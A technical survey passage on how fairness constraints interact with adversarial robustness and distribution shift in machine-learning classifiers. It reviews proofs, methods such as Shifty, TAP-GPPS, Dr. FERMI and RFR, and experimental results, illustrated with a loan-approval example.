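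Using a single threshold exaggerates the conflict. Class 1 is so wide that a very low x is more likely to come from class 1 than from class −1, but a model with one threshold must assign it to class −1. A model with two thresholds can assign cases between them to class −1 and all others to class 1. The best such model errs on 16.5% of unaltered cases, and the best one with equal error rates errs on 19% of each class. Under attack, their error rates rise to 18.0% and 21.5%. The fair model is still more vulnerable, but the difference shrinks from 12 points to less than 4.

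The example also only just meets the theorem's upper limit on K, which is about 5.05 for these means and this ε. Tran and colleagues plot another case with K = 10, which the theorem does not cover.

They then tested deep networks on UTKFace (more than 20,000 photographs of faces), CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The UTKFace networks had to predict one of five ethnicities or one of nine age bands and, as before, the classes also served as the protected groups. Training penalized differences between each group's average loss and the overall average. As the penalty's weight grew, the gaps between groups shrank, ordinary errors generally rose and cases moved closer to the boundary. On the ethnicity task, the fair networks had up to 9% more boundary errors, meaning correct answers that an attack can flip.

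The trend held for several network designs, two kinds of attack and a second fairness method, which gives extra weight to groups with high losses. Because the distance to the decision boundary is hard to compute in a deep network, Tran and colleagues used the difference between the model's two highest class probabilities instead. This difference measures confidence, which can fall without the boundary getting closer, so the attack results are better evidence. Combining the fairness penalty with adversarial training did not remove the conflict. Training against larger perturbations moved cases away from the boundary but produced many more ordinary errors, and a heavier fairness penalty moved the cases closer again.

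Their proposed remedy is to change the loss. Common losses grow without limit as a wrong answer gets further from the boundary, so a few badly misclassified cases can dominate a group's average. A penalty that equalises average losses then pushes the boundary deep into the other group. The ramp loss has a ceiling of 1:

ℓ = min( 1, max( 0, 1 − Y·f(X) ) )

Here Y is −1 or 1, and f(X) is the model's score, whose sign gives the prediction. If Y is 1 and the score is −4, the standard logistic loss is about 4 and the exponential loss about 55, but the ramp loss is 1. In most of their tests, networks trained with the ramp loss were both fairer and more robust than those trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. However, the ramp loss can only reduce the conflict. In the Gaussian example, every error counts as 1, which is a bounded loss, and the conflict still appears. The ramp loss is also flat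 for every misclassified case, so it gives the training algorithm no direction for correcting those cases.

Fairness and adversarial robustness can be compatible when the protected groups are not the output classes. On US census income data, Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, found models with higher accuracy under attack and a smaller demographic parity gap between men and women than standard training produced. However, adversarial training can also harm fairness by widening accuracy gaps between output classes, as the position paper *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out.

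### Resistance to attack against a change of population

Adversarial training can make a model depend more on spurious features. Such a model does worse in a new population where those features no longer go with the label. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derive this for linear regression. In their model, the outcome is a weighted sum of core features plus random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but have no effect on the outcome, and all features follow normal distributions. If a model uses weights θ, its average worst-case squared error is

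L(θ) = c₂σ² + ( c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q )²

where σ² is the mean squared error on unaltered data, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. The term ‖θ‖_q is a measure of the size of the weights that depends on the attack norm.

An attacker can shift any single prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, and shifting it that far away from the true value adds the whole amount to the existing error. Squaring the total and averaging it over normally distributed errors gives the expression above. Without an attack, the expression reduces to σ², and the best model puts no weight on spurious features. Under attack, accepting a slightly larger σ in return for smaller weights can lower the average squared error, and using spurious features is one way to make the weights smaller.

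Suppose a core feature has a weight of 1, and a spurious feature on the same scale almost always has the same value. Giving each a weight of 0.5 hardly changes the predictions. Whether it reduces the size of the weights depends on the norm.

| Attack norm | What the attacker's budget limits | Size of the weights | Core feature only | Split between both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Sum of the changes to all features | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
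| ℓ2 | Straight-line length of the change | Root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one feature | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Splitting the weight helps against an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack because the attacker must spread a fixed budget over more features, but it gains nothing against an ℓ∞ attack, which can move every feature by ε at once. Using the spurious feature then helps only if its scale is larger. If its values were three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of one third would contribute as much to the prediction as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the attacker could shift the prediction by only a third as much.

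Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. As ε grew, ℓ1 and ℓ2 training shifted more weight to the spurious features. ℓ∞ training did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. When the researchers disturbed the correlations, models that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable than models restricted to the core ones.

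By the same reasoning, if a lender sets a separate limit εⱼ on changes to each feature, an attacker can shift the prediction by at most the sum of εⱼ|θⱼ|. A feature that no applicant can falsify, such as a verified postcode, has a limit of zero and adds nothing to that sum. Adversarial training would therefore tend to shift weight from declared income to postcode, even if postcode predicts repayment only in the home region or is a proxy for ethnicity.

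Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers to see whether real networks behave this way. The classifiers were ResNets, a common type of network, in two sizes, trained on ImageNet photographs with two attack norms and five values of ε for each norm. The table compares the ten ℓ2 models and the ten ℓ∞ models with standard training.

| Benchmark | Measure | ℓ2 models | ℓ∞ models |
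|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when an object's new background comes from a random class instead of its own | 9 of 10 lost more | 5 of 10 lost more |
| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost when land birds appear over water and water birds over land | 10 of 10 lost more | 6 of 10 lost more |
| RIVAL10 | Sensitivity to noise on the object relative to noise on the background | Lower | Lower |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Sensitivity to noise on core regions relative to spurious ones | Lower | No consistent drop |
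| ObjectNet | Accuracy on household objects in unusual settings, relative to ImageNet accuracy | Lower | Lower |

On ImageNet-9, the larger ResNet trained with the highest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7% for the standard version.

Adversarially trained models are also less accurate on ordinary images. That same ResNet classified only 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, against 75.8% with standard training. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues added a control, ImageNet-C, which applies noise and blur to both object and background and so preserves the correlation between them. The adversarially trained models lost accuracy on ImageNet-C roughly in proportion to their lower starting point, but they lost more than that on ObjectNet. ObjectNet changes viewpoint and rotation as well as background, so it doesn't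 isolate the effect of backgrounds, but together with the other benchmarks it provides good evidence that the ℓ2 models rely more on backgrounds.

The evidence is weaker for ℓ∞ training, which even seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in some wider networks. The theory does not explain this reduction. It also assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, but a spurious colour, for instance, may belong to the object itself. Training method may not be the main influence on reliance. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a study that ranked ImageNet images by their spurious cues and found that reliance on such cues depends more on the training data than on the training method.

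Relying on a spurious feature does harm only if the feature stops correlating with the class. In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted most images from five CIFAR-10 classes red and most from the other five green, and kept the tints in the test images. As the link between tint and class grew stronger, the model's accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as its accuracy on unaltered images.

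### When the conflict reverses

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions in which ℓ∞ perturbations make a model rely less on a spurious feature. In their setup, each case has a core feature, which always points to the true label apart from noise, and a spurious feature. The strength of the bias, ζ, is the share of training cases in which the spurious feature points to the true label. At 0.5 the spurious feature carries no information, and at 0.95 it points to the wrong label in one case out of twenty.

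Their other factor is separability, which measures how far apart a feature's two clusters of values lie relative to their spread. If the clusters have centres μ and −μ and covariance Σ, then

m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

For a single number with a standard deviation of 1, m is μ². A classifier can put 84% of cases in the correct cluster when μ = 1 and 98% when μ = 2.

Separability matters even without an attack. Let ζ = 0.95, and let m₁ and m₂ be the separability of the core and spurious features. If m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, then under the formulas for clean data, the best linear classifier is right in 98% of cases where the spurious feature agrees with the label, but in only 28% where it disagrees. If m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 1, it is right in 99% of cases where they agree and 94% where they disagree.

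To study perturbations, Wang and colleagues simplify adversarial training to two stages. They train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to perturb every training case once, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They compare the two classifiers on a population with ζ = 0.5, where the spurious feature is useless. They solve the equations for ε = 0.01 and cluster centres from 0.5 to 3 standard deviations from the midpoint.

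When the bias was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could lower accuracy in the new population, as Moayeri's results would suggest. But under moderate bias, ℓ∞ perturbations raised that accuracy for a wide range of separabilities. They could also raise it under strong bias if the core feature was easier to separate.

A rough calculation shows why. An ℓ∞ perturbation shifts both features by the same ε, which does proportionally more damage to the feature with the weaker average signal. The core feature's signal is μ₁. The spurious feature's signal is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because the cases where it misleads partly cancel those where it helps. With μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 and ζ = 0.6, the spurious signal is 0.4, so the perturbation damages it more and the second classifier relies on it less. With ζ = 0.95, the spurious signal is 1.8, and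 the core feature is damaged more. An ℓ2 perturbation moves a feature further when the first classifier gives it more weight, and it produced no consistent gain.

These results might explain some of the exceptions under ℓ∞ in Moayeri's experiments, but nobody has tested that. Wang and colleagues used only synthetic data with two features, and their ε was 1% of a standard deviation, much smaller than a determined attacker might use. Real adversarial training renews its perturbations at every step. It showed the same pattern in their simulations, but they have not proved that it always will. Their model also takes the features as given, whereas a neural network learns its own. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found in *Complexity Matters* that networks learn core features more slowly when spurious features are simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, which is some evidence that the same two factors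 matter in networks.

The printed formula for group accuracy on perturbed data can give values above 100%. The proof starts from a correct expression, so the printed formula looks like a misprint.

### Questions to ask of the data

A designer can find out which of these cases applies before committing to a joint method. The checks below need a standard model, a trial run of adversarial training and some knowledge of where the data came from.

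1. Are the protected groups also the output classes? If they aren't, the Gaussian proof does not apply and the designer has to measure the effect directly, by counting the correct decisions that an allowed change could flip before and after the fairness correction. A broker who wants approvals can exploit only defaulters just below the approval cutoff. Suppose the lender lowers group B's cutoff, and the number of defaulters within reach of it rises from 3 to 12. The correction has then made attacks easier. If the number stays at 3, it has not.

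2. How much of the gap has to close, and at whose expense? Training with several penalty weights shows how quickly the error under attack rises as the gap narrows. Recording each group's error rate separately will reveal levelling down.

3. Which features can an attacker alter, and by how much? With a limit set for each feature, the lender can check whether adversarial training has moved weight to those with a limit of zero. If those features are tied to one region or to a protected group, the model may have become less reliable elsewhere, or less fair.

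4. Which features might be spurious, and how strong is the bias? Separability alone cannot answer this. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that classes were almost as easy to separate using only spurious features as using only core ones. Identifying a spurious feature takes knowledge of the subject or data from a second place. Once the lender suspects one, such as the broker's name, it can estimate ζ by counting how often the feature points to the true outcome.

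5. Is the core feature or the spurious one easier to separate? For photographs, a designer can train one classifier to recognise the object with the background removed, and another to recognise the type of background with the object removed. Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, consider it feasible to assess separability even when real features are intertwined, but Wang, Pan and Wang still call it challenging for complex data. In a loan file, the broker's name is recorded outright, so a model can read it without error. If the bias is also strong, the lender should expect the unfavourable case.

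6. Will the correlation hold in the new population? The most direct test is to gather cases in which the suspected feature and the label disagree, such as defaulters who came through the broker from the prosperous town, and compare the standard and adversarially trained models on them. If the adversarially trained model loses more accuracy there than it does on ordinary cases, the conflict is present in the lender's own data.

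## Training for fairness that survives a change of population

If the checks leave the lender willing to go ahead, it has to train a model at home that will be fair in a region where nobody has yet repaid or defaulted. The usual way to train a fair model is to add a penalty to the loss:

minimise over θ: average loss + λ · unfairness

Here λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for fairness. In ordinary fair training, both terms are computed from home data. Most of the methods below replace the unfairness term with an estimate or a worst case for the new population. The right replacement depends on what the designer knows about the coming shift.

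### Only the proportions of groups change

Suppose the lender knows that 30% of applicants in the new region were born abroad, compared with 5% at home, and believes that each kind of applicant is otherwise the same. This shift cannot change the gap between people born at home and abroad, because each group keeps its own approval rate. It can change the gap between men and women. Let birth abroad be equally common in both sexes, and let the model approve these shares:

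| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 70% |
| Women | 80% | 50% |

The demographic parity gap between the sexes is 1 percentage point at home and 6 in the new region.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues designed Shifty to train models that stay fair when the population changes, in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022). *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes how Shifty works.

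1. Split the home data into two parts.
2. Train a fair candidate model on the first part, by any method.
3. On the second part, compute an upper bound on the gap in the new population that holds with high confidence. This step uses the new proportions if the designer knows them, or intervals that contain them.
4. If the bound is within the fairness allowance τ, return the model. Otherwise return "no solution found".

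Shifty can return "No solution found" even when a fair model exists. Suppose the second part holds 2,000 people, of whom 100 were born abroad, and τ is a demographic parity gap of 10 points. To imitate the new region, each person born abroad must count six times, so the estimate depends heavily on those 100 people. If a model's true gap is 6 points, ordinary sampling theory gives a 95% upper bound of typically about 11 points, and Shifty would reject the model. With 8,000 people, the bound would fall to about 9 points and the model would probably pass. A lender that gets no solution can collect more data on the rare group, narrow the interval for that group's share, try another candidate, or leave the decisions to its clerks.

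Giguere and colleagues published their results only as graphs, but two teams have rerun the experiments. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, confirmed that the fairness guarantee held on US census data and a Brazilian dataset. They could not confirm that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, added a new dataset and a different classifier. According to their code repository, *fact guarantee*, Shifty never returned an unfair model and was about 3% less accurate than other fair methods. They found too little evidence to conclude that more data makes Shifty less likely to return "no solution found".

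The accuracy comparisons are hard to interpret because, as Buchner and colleagues point out, Shifty and the methods it was compared with used different classifiers and optimisers. The original code also searches for parameters without gradients, which takes more time and data. In principle Shifty works with any model, but a large neural network would need a different implementation.

The guarantee no longer holds if anything besides the proportions changes. The stability framework of Taturyan and colleagues also gives guarantees across a range of proportions, without requiring the designer to know which will occur.

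### Only the features change

Equal opportunity can fail under covariate shift, where the mix of applicants changes but people with the same file still repay at the same rate. Suppose group B consists of salaried workers, 80% of whom would repay, and seasonal workers, 40% of whom would. The model approves all the salaried workers and none of the seasonal ones. If 75% of the group is salaried, the model approves 60 of every 70 applicants who would repay, or 86%. If only 50% is salaried, it approves 40 of every 60, or 67%. If group A does not change, its advantage grows by 19 points.

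*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2021), by Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, treats training as a game between a predictor P̂ and an opponent who chooses the labels. In essence, the problem is

min over fair P̂ of max over Q of E[ −log P̂(y | x) ]

The features x come from unlabelled cases in the new population, and the opponent's rule Q assigns a label to each. Q can be any rule that reproduces chosen statistics of the home data, such as the average income of people who repaid. The predictor must keep its loss low even under the allowed rule that makes it highest, while meeting the fairness requirement in the new population.

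This makes predictions less confident for unfamiliar applicants. If seasonal workers were rare at home, the home statistics barely limit which labels the opponent can give them, so the predictor's safest output is a probability near 50%. That is sensible when the data are thin, but it makes the model of little use in a region where most applicants are unfamiliar. The method also has to estimate how common each kind of applicant is in both populations, which becomes difficult with many features.

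Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, compared this method with their own on US census data. They trained income models on data from California, Texas, Utah or Virginia and tested each model on all 50 states. Their method generally gave a better combination of accuracy and equal opportunity across the states. The comparison did not isolate covariate shift, though, since the states also differ in how income is distributed between the sexes.

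### The frequency of labels changes within groups

Suppose a local factory closes and more people in group B default, but those who would repay and those who would default each look like their earlier counterparts in the group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses this case. For a fixed model, each group's true and false positive rates depend only on what its repayers and defaulters look like, so these rates stay the same. A model that satisfied equalised odds or equal opportunity before the shift therefore still does, without retraining.

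Other criteria drift. If b is the share of a group that would repay, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

approval rate = b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR

share of approved applicants who repay = b · TPR / approval rate

Predictive parity requires the share of approved applicants who repay to be equal across groups. Suppose a lender's model satisfies equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. In group A, 80% of applicants would repay, and 95% of approved applicants do. When the share of group B that would repay falls from 60% to 40%, the share of its approved applicants who repay falls from 87% to 75%. The gap in predictive parity therefore grows from 8 points to 20, and the gap in demographic parity grows from 14 points to 28.

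Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift only if the changes happen to cancel. With changes b′ − b in the two groups, the condition is

(b′₀ − b₀)(TPR₀ − FPR₀) = (b′₁ − b₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁)

(Elsewhere the paper suggests that it is enough for b to change by the same ratio in both groups, but this does not follow from its equations.)

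A lender committed to demographic parity therefore has to adjust the model. Asiaee and Aryan propose doing this with TAP-GPPS, which needs unlabelled applications from the new region with each applicant's group recorded.

1. Train a model at home whose scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay.
2. Estimate b in each new group from the model's own predictions. If the model approves 48% of group B, and its TPR and FPR are still 90% and 20%, then b = (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 40%.
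3. Correct the scores with Bayes' rule. When b falls from 60% to 40%, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.51.
4. For each of several approval rates, find the cut-off in each group that produces it.
5. Choose the rate with the lowest estimated error among those that keep the parity gap within the allowance.

The correction in step 3 never changes the order of applicants within a group, so once the lender has fixed a group's approval rate, it approves the same people with or without the correction. This explains why a simpler baseline, which equalised approval rates using the uncorrected scores, did almost as well on simulated data where the positive shares of the two groups changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. The equalised odds gap in the table is the difference in TPR plus the difference in FPR.

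| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equalised odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 82.7% | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Equal approval rates, uncorrected scores | 81.0% | 2.3 | 14.9 |
| TAP-GPPS | 81.0% | 2.0 | 15.2 |

Closing the parity gap opened a larger gap in equalised odds, so the designer has to choose between the two criteria.

On the Adult census data, TAP-GPPS lost more accuracy when the groups had become more different. When 20% of one sex and 25% of the other had high incomes, it cut the parity gap from 14.9 points to 0.4 and lost half a point of accuracy. With shares of 15% and 40%, it cut the gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lost 2.5 points. On the simulated data, about 500 unlabelled cases per group were enough to bring the gap below 5 points.

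Asiaee and Aryan created the shifts in these experiments by simulation or resampling, so the central assumption held by construction. In practice, a 48% approval rate in group B could mean that fewer people would repay, or that 60% still would but good borrowers now have lower incomes and the model approves only 67% of them. The method always assumes the first explanation, so in the second case it would miss a serious failure of equal opportunity. It also uses a separate cut-off for each group, which a lender should discuss with its lawyers.

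### The size of the change has a limit, but its direction is unknown

A designer may know only roughly how far the population could shift. For this case, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how unfair an existing model could become. They do not provide a training method, but a designer can use their results to decide whether to train a different model.

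If only label frequencies change, and the share of group g that would repay changes by at most B_g, then for two groups

new parity gap ≤ home parity gap + Σ B_g · |TPR_g − FPR_g|

For the lender with equalised odds, a change of up to 20 points in group B's repayment rate alone gives a bound of 14 + 0.7 × 20 = 28 points, the gap reached in the earlier example. If group A's rate may also change by 20 points, the bound rises to 42. The bound ignores the direction of the changes, so it is loose when the groups move together. If both rates fall by the same amount, for example, the true gap stays at 14. The bound also grows as the model gets better at separating repayers from defaulters, because a more accurate model's approval rate follows the repayment rate more closely.

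For covariate shift, let a_g be the group's approval rate at home, and w_g(x) the number of times more common applicants of type x are in the new population. The bound is

new parity gap ≤ home parity gap + Σ √( a_g(1 − a_g) · Var(w_g) )

In the example of salaried and seasonal workers, the variance is 1/3 and the added term is 25 points, which equals the fall in group B's approval rate from 75% to 50%. The bound is exact here because the model uses only the type of job. Changes in features that the model does not use would increase the variance without affecting anyone's approval.

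Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on about 1.6 million US census records, with sex as the protected group. For models trained on 2014 data and used in the same state in 2018, the label-shift bound exceeded the real change in the parity gap but was of the same order of magnitude. For models moved between states, the covariate-shift bound on the parity gap was useful only for some approval cut-offs. A designer who expects both kinds of shift cannot simply add the two bounds.

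#### A worst case for the fairness penalty

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn built a worst case into training. Dr. FERMI solves

minimise over θ: average loss + λ · max over Q in a ball of Tr(QᵀQ)

The matrix Q has an entry P(ŷ, z) / √( P(ŷ) P(z) ) for each prediction ŷ and group z, and Tr(QᵀQ) is the sum of the squares of all entries. The sum is 1 if predictions are independent of group. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions, it is 1 + r², where r is the correlation between approval and group. The ball, of radius δ, limits how far Q's singular values (numbers that describe the strength of the dependence) may move from their home values. For one choice of ball, the worst case reduces to

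r² + 2δ|r| + a constant

The lender whose approval rates are 76% and 53% has an r of about 0.23. With δ = 0.1, the extra term nearly doubles the penalty. If the gap were a tenth as large, the term would multiply the penalty by almost ten. Training therefore continues to reduce small gaps that an ordinary squared penalty would leave.

The paper claims to guarantee that, for any shift, some choice of λ and δ makes the demographic parity gap in the new population as small as the designer likes. A simple case contradicts this. Suppose one feature perfectly predicts who will repay, and half of each group in the training population would repay. Approving exactly those people gives zero loss and a zero gap, so it is optimal for every λ and δ. In a new region where 80% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, the same model has a gap of 40 percentage points. The proof shows that a large λ makes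 the dependence small in the training population, then wrongly applies the same limit to the worst case in the ball. The claimed guarantee also does not cover accuracy, as Baharlouei and Razaviyayn acknowledge.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained models on Californian data with four groups defined by race and sex, and tuned every method to an equal opportunity gap of 2 points in California. The table shows averages over the 50 states. FERMI is the same method without the worst-case training. The version with CVaR (conditional value at risk) also trains for accuracy on the hardest cases.

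| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FERMI | 70.2% | 5.1 |
| Dr. FERMI, ℓ1 ball | 70.1% | 3.9 |
| Dr. FERMI, ℓ2 ball | 69.7% | 3.5 |
| Dr. FERMI with CVaR, ℓ1 ball | 70.9% | 4.7 |

Under Dr. FERMI, the fairness gap still grew outside the training data, but less than under FERMI. The reason is unclear. For yes-or-no predictions, every version of the penalty depends only on how strongly predictions and groups are related in the training data. If the two methods had reached the same dependence there and solved their optimisation problems exactly, their models should have been equally accurate on that data, and probably identical. Dr. FERMI's advantage may come from tuning or from the optimiser's behaviour. The choice of training state also mattered. Models trained on data from Utah, which had the largest initial gap of the 50 states, stayed fairer in other states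 than models trained on data from Virginia, which had the smallest.

#### A worst case for the model's weights

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, start from a simple inequality. The parity gap in a new population is at most the gap at home plus the change in each group's average score. To keep those changes small without any data from the new population, they disturb the model instead. Their method, robust fairness regularisation (RFR), minimises

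loss + λ · ( home parity gap + D_A + D_B )

D_g = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of [ group g's average score with weights θ + v − its average score with weights θ ]

If small changes to the weights can't raise a group's average score much, a small change in the applicants might not move it much either. The trainer approximates the highest average score that a small weight change can give each group by taking one step in the direction that raises the score fastest. It then computes the gradient for the update at the shifted weights.

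Jiang and colleagues justify this with a theorem showing that any shift has the same effect on the average loss as some change to the weights. But the theorem does not limit the size of that change, which may be far larger than the radius ρ. A lender also has no way to convert "5% more seasonal workers" into a value of ρ.

The table gives each method's accuracy and demographic parity gap in three of the tests. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to guess people's group from the model's output, and trains the model to make this harder. The method is unrelated to adversarial perturbations.

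| Method | Adult, mild simulated shift | Adult, strong simulated shift | Income, Michigan to California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.1%, 15.1 points | 82.1%, 15.2 points | 75.6%, 5.2 points |
| Parity penalty at home | 80.6%, 3.8 points | 80.6%, 3.7 points | 75.5%, 2.9 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 78.8%, 0.8 points | 79.0%, 1.3 points | 73.4%, 1.0 points |
| RFR | 78.8%, 0.4 points | 80.2%, 1.8 points | 74.6%, 1.4 points |

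RFR had the smallest gap under the mild shift. In the other two tests, adversarial debiasing had a smaller gap but lower accuracy. Jiang and colleagues attribute RFR's shrinking lead to its one-step approximation, which works best for small changes. The simulated shifts may also have been too small to test whether fairness survives, since the gap under standard training hardly changed between the mild and strong shifts. The move from Michigan to California is better evidence. There, RFR halved the gap left by the ordinary parity penalty and lost about one point of accuracy.

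### Unlabelled data from the new population are available

A lender receives applications from the new region before it knows which loans will be repaid. An, Che and colleagues use this kind of unlabelled data in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022). In their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they describe fair consistency regularisation as the key component of their algorithm.

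It is a kind of self-training, in which the model's own predictions on unlabelled cases serve as provisional labels. The model learns to give the same answer when a case is altered in a way that should not matter, such as a photograph with different lighting. In essence, training minimises

home loss + home unfairness + λ · inconsistency on unlabelled cases, balanced across groups

Balancing the groups matters because self-training can help one group more than another. If the model is consistent for 95% of group A and 70% of a smaller group B, the overall average may look good while group B gains little. Weighting the groups evenly directs more of the training towards group B.

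Consistency training relies on the model already being mostly right. If the model wrongly predicts default for most seasonal workers in group B, the training can make that mistake more consistent. The method also requires alterations that preserve the true label. These are easy to find for photographs but much harder for loan files, where a slightly different income might change the chance of repayment.

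That may be one reason it did poorly in tests by Jiang and colleagues, which used tables of census data. When the data shifted from Michigan to California, it left a parity gap of 5.1 points, almost the same as standard training, and was 1.3 points less accurate. These results come from a rival team, so they are not conclusive.

### The causal structure is known

Designers often try to remove an unwanted association by balancing the training data. They weight the cases so that label and group become independent, with

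weight = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z)

Whether this helps depends on what causes what. A causal graph records this with arrows from causes to effects.

Consider a model that detects a lung disease from scans. The disease and the patient's sex both affect the scan:

disease → scan ← sex

This is called anti-causal prediction, because the model infers a cause from its effect. Suppose half the patients in the training data have the disease, and 90% of the sick patients but only 10% of the healthy ones are men. The scan reveals the patient's sex. It may also show a shadow, whose presence or absence correctly indicates whether the patient has the disease in 80% of cases for both sexes. When the two clues disagree, sex is the more reliable one in these data, so standard training produces a model that classifies every man as sick and every woman as healthy. The model is right for 90% of patients like those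 in the training data, but for only 50% at a hospital where the disease is equally common in both sexes.

Balancing gives the sick women and healthy men a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 0.56. Sex then carries no information about the disease, so the model learns to use the shadow. This makes the model both fairer and more robust. It finds 80% of the sick patients of each sex, and its accuracy is 80% wherever the arrows work the same way.

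In *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) study the connection between equalised odds and stable performance when the link between label and group changes. In their experiments on detecting pneumonia from X-rays, methods designed for robustness often enforced equalised odds better than methods designed for fairness.

In lending, the arrows may run the other way:

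group → income → repayment

Suppose 90% of people with high incomes and 30% of people with low incomes repay their loans, regardless of group. Groups A and B are the same size, but 80% of group A have high incomes, compared with only 30% of group B. If the lender balances the data and trains a model that uses group as an input, the model learns the following chances of repayment.

| Applicant | True chance | Chance after balancing |
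|---|---|---|
| High income, group A | 90% | 81% |
| High income, group B | 90% | 94% |
| Low income, group A | 30% | 17% |
| Low income, group B | 30% | 44% |

Balancing has created a new difference between people with the same income, and it has not made the decisions fairer. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender still approves exactly the people with high incomes, including 92% of the good borrowers in group A and 56% of those in group B. The original model would have stayed accurate in any region where income affects repayment in the same way.

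*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024), by Schrouff and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion more generally. Balancing the data is often not equivalent to removing the unwanted arrow from the graph, and it can interfere with other remedies such as a fairness penalty. If the graph is known, a designer can instead look for features whose relation to the label should stay stable. *Fair Predictors under Distribution Shift* (2019), by Singh and colleagues, develops this approach.

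The graph also helps the designer choose among the other methods. Suppose incomes in group B rise, so that 50% of the group now have high incomes. The share that would repay goes from 48% to 60%, which looks like a change in label frequencies. But the average income of those who would repay has also risen, so the assumption behind TAP-GPPS fails. TAP-GPPS would estimate from the new approval rate that 88% of the group would repay. The true positive rate also rises, from 56% to 75%, so equal opportunity is not stable here. The designer should use a method for covariate shift.

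Asiaee and Aryan list credit risk among the uses where their assumption is plausible. It may be plausible there if a local shock makes people default regardless of what is in their files. Even within one dataset, the better assumption can depend on whether the model is applied in a new place or at a later time. When Chen and colleagues compared the census populations, several features shifted more than the labels between states, but the labels shifted more than the features over time within a state.

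| Expected shift | Method | What has to stay the same | What the designer needs from the new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions of groups | Shifty | Features and labels within each group | The new proportions, or intervals for them |
| Features only | Rezaei and colleagues' robust training | Chance of each label for people with the same features | Unlabelled cases |
| Label frequencies within groups, with equalised odds as the aim | Keep the fair model | Features of positive and negative cases within each group | Nothing |
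| Label frequencies within groups, with demographic parity as the aim | TAP-GPPS | Features of positive and negative cases within each group | Unlabelled cases with groups recorded |
| Limited change in an unknown direction | Chen and colleagues' bounds to check the model; Dr. FERMI or RFR to train it | For the bounds, either labels given features or features given labels; for the training methods, no condition that a designer can easily check | For the bounds, a limit on the change; for training, nothing |
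| Unknown change, with unlabelled data available | Fair consistency regularisation | True labels when cases are slightly altered; the model must also start out mostly right | Unlabelled cases |
| Link between label and group, where both cause the features | Balancing the data | The way label and group affect the features | Nothing |
| Features that cause the label | Training without balancing, or a covariate-shift method | The way features affect the label | Nothing, or unlabelled cases for a covariate-shift method |

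## Training for equal robustness across output classes

Adversarial training protects some output classes much better than others, even when the training data contain the same number of examples of each class. Xu, Liu and colleagues reported this for CIFAR-10 in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021). They attacked their networks with PGD at ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. The table gives error rates for four of the ten classes.

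| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, standard training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Unaltered images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Under attack, standard training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 40.8% | 34.3% |

The attack fooled the standard model on every image, so that model's robustness did not differ between classes. Adversarial training reduced errors under attack in all four classes, but far more for cars than for cats, which opened a gap of 48 percentage points. Judged by the gap alone, the standard model would look better. The harm to cat classification is clearer on unaltered images, where the error rate for cats tripled.

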